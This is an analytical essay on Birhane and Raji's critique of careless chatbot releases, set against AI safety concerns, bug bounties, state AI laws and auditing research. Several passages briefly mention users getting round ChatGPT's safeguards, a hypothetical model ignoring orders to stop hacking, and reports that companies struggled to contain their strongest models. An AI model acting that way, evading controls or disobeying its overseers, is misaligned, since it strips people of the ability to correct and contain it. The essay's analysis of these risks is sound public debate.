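Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised Piantadosi to give the response a thumbs-down, which sends a complaint to the engineers. The advice was practical, but Altman was also asking the person who had just found the fault to work for free. Piantadosi told The Intercept that such outputs "reflect choices of those companies", a view very close to Birhane and Raji's.

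OpenAI asked users for feedback because of its policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and applying what it learns from each to the next. According to the launch post, experience with GPT-3 and the programming model Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and feedback would reveal problems that the company did not yet know about. This is a good argument for public testing to find unknown faults, but it does not justify releasing a model with known ones, such as the biased behaviour that OpenAI included in its own list of limitations.

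The company also ran a contest in which users who sent feedback could win up to $500 in API credits, which pay for use of OpenAI's models in other software. According to a footnote in the announcement, the contest was partly inspired by a report that Raji co-wrote on bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to hackers who report security flaws. Birhane and Raji's essay, published nine days after the announcement, called such feedback "uncompensated labor" and did not mention the contest.

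In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, Kenway, François and colleagues had warned that bounties can be a form of outsourcing in which pay is absent, uncertain or incomplete, and that companies usually keep the right not to disclose what the hackers find. They asked for fair pay, serious efforts to recruit people from outside computer science, and staff who could act on the reports. They also wanted a guarantee of some public disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). OpenAI offered users a chance of a voucher and did not promise in its launch post to publish what they found.

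Birhane and Raji say it is crucial to open models to "a diverse set of users" and to as wide a range of queries as possible, yet they object when a company does so and asks for reports. They also say that scholars of colour, many of them Black women, often make the crucial contributions. They give no figures for this, and some of the best-known tests of ChatGPT and Galactica came from established academics such as Piantadosi and Michael Black.

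The tension eases once the faults are separated by how common they are. If a fault appears in a share r of prompts, the chance that n prompts will reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Two hundred paid testers who write 500 prompts each produce 100,000. They are practically certain to meet a fault that occurs once in a thousand prompts, but have only a 10 per cent chance of meeting one that occurs once in a million. A million members of the public who write ten prompts each will almost certainly find both. (The sum assumes that the testers ask the kinds of things the public will ask and recognise a fault when they see it, which is the best reason to recruit testers from the groups at risk.)

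To satisfy both of Birhane and Raji's demands, the company would therefore pay a varied panel to find the common faults, and would then fix those faults or hold the model back, before opening it to everyone. The public would still find rarer faults, and the company could pay for useful reports of them, publish what it learned, and let independent researchers publish too. This would delay the release, and Taylor's team thought it could not wait.

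Practice has improved somewhat. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that are not ordinary security holes. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek, which is fifteen times the 2022 limit but still at the company's discretion. The 2022 contest particularly sought harm that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions". According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the new bounty requires a flaw that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm and that has a clear remedy. A stereotype that appears in answers to ordinary users involves no attacker and seldom has a clear remedy, so reporting it would probably earn no reward.

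Researchers who work without a company's invitation also face legal risk. Some developers use their terms of service to block safety research, or suspend the accounts of people who report flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. It summarises a study of seven leading developers, none of which gave such researchers comprehensive protection. Many AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to report problems, but more than a year later Stanford HAI found that they had kept the promise unevenly.

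Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, programmes that legally protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports on, because a flaw in one company's model often affects others. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, launched a standard promise that firms can adopt to authorise good-faith research (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). The promise covers only a firm's own systems, so if a shop builds its chatbot on another company's model, the shop's promise does not protect a tester from the model's maker.

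### The standard for release, and what the law requires

The essay's closing standard would deny "widespread release" to products that fail "the expectations of those most likely to be harmed". That leaves room for trials of the kind Ng wanted. Relying on expectations is a bigger problem, because people can expect too much of a chatbot or, after years of bad software, too little, and members of the same group will disagree.

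Birhane and Raji do not say who would speak for these groups. If the company picks the representatives, it can pick people likely to agree with it. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a study of bias bounties and queer communities, observes that audits rarely examine the power balance between auditors and the communities concerned, and that companies often turn to audits defensively, after criticism. An independent body with the power to delay a release would be a more credible judge, but Birhane and Raji do not propose one.

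Galactica's test score on sexual orientation was much worse than its overall score, and an average can hide even more when the group at risk is small. In an invented example, a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to 10 per cent of users with a rare condition, who make up 2 per cent of all users, and to 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The average is about 0.3 per cent, so the chatbot would meet a limit of 1 per cent overall while far exceeding it for users with the condition. Developers who publish only an average conceal the harm to particular groups, which is what Birhane and Raji want to know about.

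Ng's method would weigh users' gains from a model against its harms, while the essay's standard seems to give the people at risk a veto. Sometimes the people at risk are also the ones who benefit. A patient with a rare condition and no specialist nearby may run the greatest risk from a medical chatbot and also have the most to gain from it. It makes sense to compare the chatbot with the other help that patient can get, which may be a search engine that gives the wrong advice about seizures. The standard would be easier to defend if it required that a product leave no vulnerable group worse off than before, with evidence published for each group.

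American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers, though mostly to address other dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

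SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The New York and Illinois laws are similar. The harm to one person who follows bad medical advice falls far below such a threshold, as does the harm from giving a million people slightly prejudiced answers. A developer could fully comply with these laws while its chatbot kept writing Piantadosi's program.

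People with everyday injuries have to rely on older law, and the clearest case so far involves the companion service Character.AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product where the complaint concerned design defects, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. This matches Birhane and Raji's argument because it focuses on what the builder decided rather than what the model wrote.

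The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury ruled on fault. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, October 2026), though the lawsuits may not have been the cause. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the company said the service would keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, December 2026). People with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company normally share what is left with its other creditors, so even a plaintiff with a strong case may recover little.

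## How the essay's concerns differ from those of AI safety researchers

The new state laws deal mainly with dangers that Birhane and Raji never mention. Their essay doesn't discuss human extinction or AI safety, the research field that tries to keep increasingly capable systems from acting against human intent. It also doesn't discuss alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals people want it to have. It criticizes enthusiasts who saw signs of consciousness in the new models or thought they were close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at almost any intellectual task. Many safety researchers also expect AGI, so a reader could take the essay as an attack on them too. Readers have to look to Birhane and Raji's other work for their views on safety.

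### The research behind the essay

*Actionable Auditing* (2019), one of Raji's early studies, tested whether publicly naming a company makes it fix its product. In a 2018 audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Face++, whose software for guessing gender from a photograph made most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies again and added Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference between each program's error rates for the groups it served worst and best.

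| Gap in error rate (percentage points) | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5 |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4 |

The missing figures are a weakness, because without them nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the audit and how much would have happened anyway. But all three named companies released new versions within seven months, and two of them nearly closed the gap, so it is hard to argue that the errors were unavoidable. This makes it easier to understand why Birhane and Raji insist that builders control their models' failures.

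Birhane's early work was about data. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) examined the version of ImageNet that researchers used for an annual computer-vision contest. Face-detection software found people in 83,436 of its images, and the collectors had asked none of them for consent. A search by hand turned up 62 images that were pornographic or voyeuristic, some taken up women's skirts. The objection doesn't depend on the number of such images, which were a tiny share of more than a million. Prabhu and Birhane could use a commercial face-search engine to identify women in such pictures, including teachers and medical professionals.

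After this audit, MIT withdrew a different dataset, Tiny Images. According to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), it would have been very difficult to clean because its 80 million images, each 32 pixels square, were too many and too small for people to check by eye.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made a similar complaint about text in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Developers were collecting more of it than anyone could document, and the paper recommended collecting only as much as a project had the budget to document. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, and may trust a text that nobody is accountable for. For example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his Facebook greeting,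 "good morning", into "attack them".

Their environmental argument has held up less well. They cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Google researchers led by David Patterson later put the figure at about 3 tonnes. Google had an interest in a lower number, but it also knew what hardware it had used.

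The work closest to the essay is *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which appeared six months earlier. It argues that even critics of AI tend to believe sellers' claims about what the technology can do. These critics ask whether a system is fair or could be abused, but forget to ask whether it works. From a database of over 800 incidents compiled largely by journalists, Raji and her colleagues kept 283 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm. They sorted these by cause, from tasks that no system could perform to false claims by the seller.

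There is little point in asking whether a system treats every nationality alike if it flags nearly everyone as a suspected cheat. In one case, a testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating among people who had taken an English test for British visas. The company classed 97 per cent of 58,459 tests as suspicious, and the Home Office began cancelling visas without getting an expert opinion on the software. Some 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won.

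A list of incidents can't show how common failure is, because it leaves out the systems that worked. It can also pass on a mistaken explanation of a failure. Raji and colleagues attributed Google's seizure advice to the model's trouble with negation, a doubtful inference that the WIRED essay later repeated.

### What the authors have written about safety

In a short passage of *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji and colleagues call concern about losing control of a highly intelligent AI "extremely premature". They reason that the fear of badly chosen goals assumes that the industry can already make AI carry out any clearly stated goal, which the industry could not do in 2022.

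AI safety researchers fear both a system that carries out a foolish instruction too well and a capable system that doesn't do what it is told. For example, a model could be excellent at breaking into computers and still ignore an order to leave one alone. The danger would then come from its failure to follow instructions, and greater skill would increase that danger.

Raji and Dobbe (2024) engage with the field more closely in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which went online in 2024, although its latest references date from 2020. They respond to a much-cited 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, comparing problems from that paper with real events. The 2016 paper defined an accident as a case where designers had one objective in mind and the system they built did something harmful and unexpected.

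In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Safety researchers had a name for this problem, "absent supervision", and the obvious remedy is to have another person watch the operator. Uber's managers could already review how operators behaved but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Two years earlier, a Tesla on autopilot had driven into a truck in Florida. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, which is roughly what researchers mean by "safe interruptibility", but had come to rely on it too heavily to react.

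Birhane and Raji's medical example is IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million. Privacy law made patients' records unavailable, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

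Raji and Dobbe conclude that engineers cannot make a system safe by perfecting the system alone, and the cases support this well. They want safety requirements to come from wide discussion that includes the people affected, with real opportunities to dissent. They also want researchers to check theories of danger against actual accidents. This is harder to do for a danger that has not occurred yet, and neither the car nor Watson was capable of working around its supervisors.

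Raji argued more bluntly for putting present harms first in "AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future", an October 2023 article for The Atlantic written after attending a closed forum on AI in the US Senate. In a 2020 paper on robot rights, Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argued that philosophers debating whether machines deserve rights should attend to human welfare instead, including that of the badly paid workers who label data for AI. The paper isn't about safety, but it also turns from a speculative question to people the industry already affects.

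### What safety-minded writers made of ChatGPT

Three days after the essay appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander also wrote about ChatGPT's launch, in a post titled "Perhaps It Is A Bad Thing That The World's Leading AI Companies Cannot Control Their AIs". OpenAI had worked hard to stop ChatGPT from producing offensive or dangerous text, but users had got round its efforts within days. Alexander thought this was tolerable in a chatbot, but he worried that companies would go on to build far more powerful systems with methods that were already failing.

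Birhane and Raji would accept Alexander's facts, and they had complained about the same kind of output. But they treat a racist answer as harm to someone, for which OpenAI should be held responsible, while Alexander treats it mainly as a warning about later systems. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT never to give racist answers, that would resolve much of Birhane and Raji's complaint. Alexander could still ask whether the training had changed the model's dispositions or had only fixed the cases someone thought to test.

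Safety researchers disagreed about the launch. In "Should GPT Exist?" (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, argued against suppressing such models. He was eager to learn from them and thought their mixture of brilliance and stupidity made them more interesting. That is a reason for scientists to have access to a model, but it does little to justify giving the model to a parent with a question about breast milk.

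Helen Toner's concerns were closer to the essay's. She was on OpenAI's board when she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which criticised the company's conduct. They argued that outsiders have more reason to think a promise about AI is sincere if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. They contrasted Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude, with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have set off among competitors. Birhane and Raji also object to careless release, but they don't discuss races between companies. A race makes their demand harder to meet, because a company that waits may lose its users to one that doesn't.

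### Where the two sides part

For Birhane and Raji, the people whom existing systems hurt come first, especially those with little power to complain. Many safety researchers give great weight to catastrophe because it would affect everyone. Their reasoning often comes down to a comparison between the known harm H from present systems and

expected harm from catastrophe = p × D

where p is its probability and D the number of deaths. If p is one in a thousand and D is eight billion, the expected harm is eight million deaths. If p is one in a million, it falls to 8,000. So the answer depends almost entirely on p, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate it. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Lovely (2024), in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, cites, nearly half gave a chance of at least 10 per cent that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly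 severe loss of human power. Such a survey shows that the worry is common among specialists, but it is still a collection of opinions.

Critics in AI ethics also distrust adding up harms and benefits, because the total cannot show whether the poor bear the harms while the rich get the benefits. Bender and colleagues point out that the risks and benefits of language technology fall on different people.

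The sides also differ about what counts as evidence. Raji wants documented cases, which have the advantage that a court or regulator can check them. Safety researchers would answer that some dangers could be so catastrophic that nobody would get to learn from the first case. For these, they rely on theory and on laboratory tests designed to provoke bad behaviour before it can do serious harm. Critics reply that such tests can be artificial. Both objections are fair, and neither method can replace the other.

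This difference comes from a disagreement about how capable the models would become. The people in AI ethics whom Lovely interviewed mostly expected more of what they already saw, such as discrimination in lending and harsher surveillance at work. Since then, capabilities have grown much faster than most of them expected. Machine-written proofs of long-open conjectures make it hard to dismiss powerful AI as marketing hype, though they don't show that such systems will act against people.

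The two groups propose different remedies because they fear different harms. Birhane and Raji want the people most at risk to set the standard for release, and they would hold a company liable or keep its product off the market. Safety researchers more often look to technical evaluators and governments, and many would slow the development as well as the sale of the most capable systems.

### Common ground

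Both sides want serious testing before release, and neither trusts companies to evaluate their own systems. In *Actionable Auditing*, for example, Raji and Buolamwini measured IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women at 16.97 per cent, while IBM reported 3.46 per cent on its own version of the test. IBM had counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. *Decoding Intentions* also starts from distrust of unsupported assurances.

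Work on AI safety has also drawn on some of this research. Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could end humanity, oversaw the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which has a section on products that don't work and reprints the list of failure types from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. Dobbe was not satisfied, and summed up the complaint in the title of a response to the full report, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

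### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna responded in Scientific American that the real threat was harm such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, and that companies' doomsday talk was hype. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* criticizes stories about superintelligence for "drawing attention from present systems of control toward distant catastrophe".

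Safety advocates reply that people can hold both concerns, just as they can worry about both climate change and oil spills. But Lovely reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in 2022 that some people who work on long-term AI policy "ignore" or "minimize" the immediate problems, or don't consider them at all.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or praised its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but did not reduce their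 concern about present harms such as bias. Participants were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against a large effect on public opinion, but it can't rule out a very small one. A survey comparing two groups of about 900 people can measure the difference between their average answers only to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. A few headlines in a survey are also a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

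The experiments leave the political claim mostly open because participants can report any amount of worry about every risk on the list, while a Senate committee has a limited number of hearings and a foundation can't fund every grant. Finding out whether concern about extinction has crowded out concern about discrimination in these institutions would require comparing budgets, staff and legislation over time. SB 53 shows that lawmakers can write a law about catastrophic risks, but not that they would otherwise have written one about biased chatbots.

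The experiments also don't test Birhane and Raji's claim, which is about hype over what models can do. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends that argument to the promise that AGI will arrive soon, which it says is skewing many debates about AI's effects on society. A warning of extinction may make people more cautious about AI in general, while praise for a chatbot may lead them to trust its medical advice. To test the effects of hype, researchers would need to show people such praise and then see whether they checked the chatbot's answers.

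### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

In November 2026 the contrast became a practical problem. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

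Keeping a model internal would satisfy the essay's closing standard for release, since patients can't get bad advice from a model they can't use. But it would do much less for someone who fears losing control of AI. An internal model can still write the company's software and help build its successor, and it may have access to computers from which it could cause damage outside. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

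A model kept inside the company would also disappoint Birhane and Raji because the varied outsiders they want as testers couldn't access it. The public would have to rely on the company's own account of what the model does, which both traditions have good reason to distrust. Giving independent evaluators access to unreleased models would partly address both concerns.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan draw on both sides in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Narayanan had been a prominent sceptic. He dismissed the case for urgent action on existential risk in Semafor's *The Princeton researchers calling out AI snake oil* (2023) and said that "scaling has already basically stopped yielding dividends". He and his co-authors now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect that AI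 will automate AI research, though they don't assume this must lead to superintelligence.

Like Birhane and Raji, they are interested in the institutions around the model. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which fits a year in which models proved theorems but still answered simple questions unreliably. They propose institutional reform and greater resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them.

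Resilience works better against frequent harms that leave time to learn, such as bad medical advice, than against a single irreversible failure. It also takes time to build, and safety researchers who expect AI to speed up its own development will doubt that hospitals and legislatures can reform soon enough.
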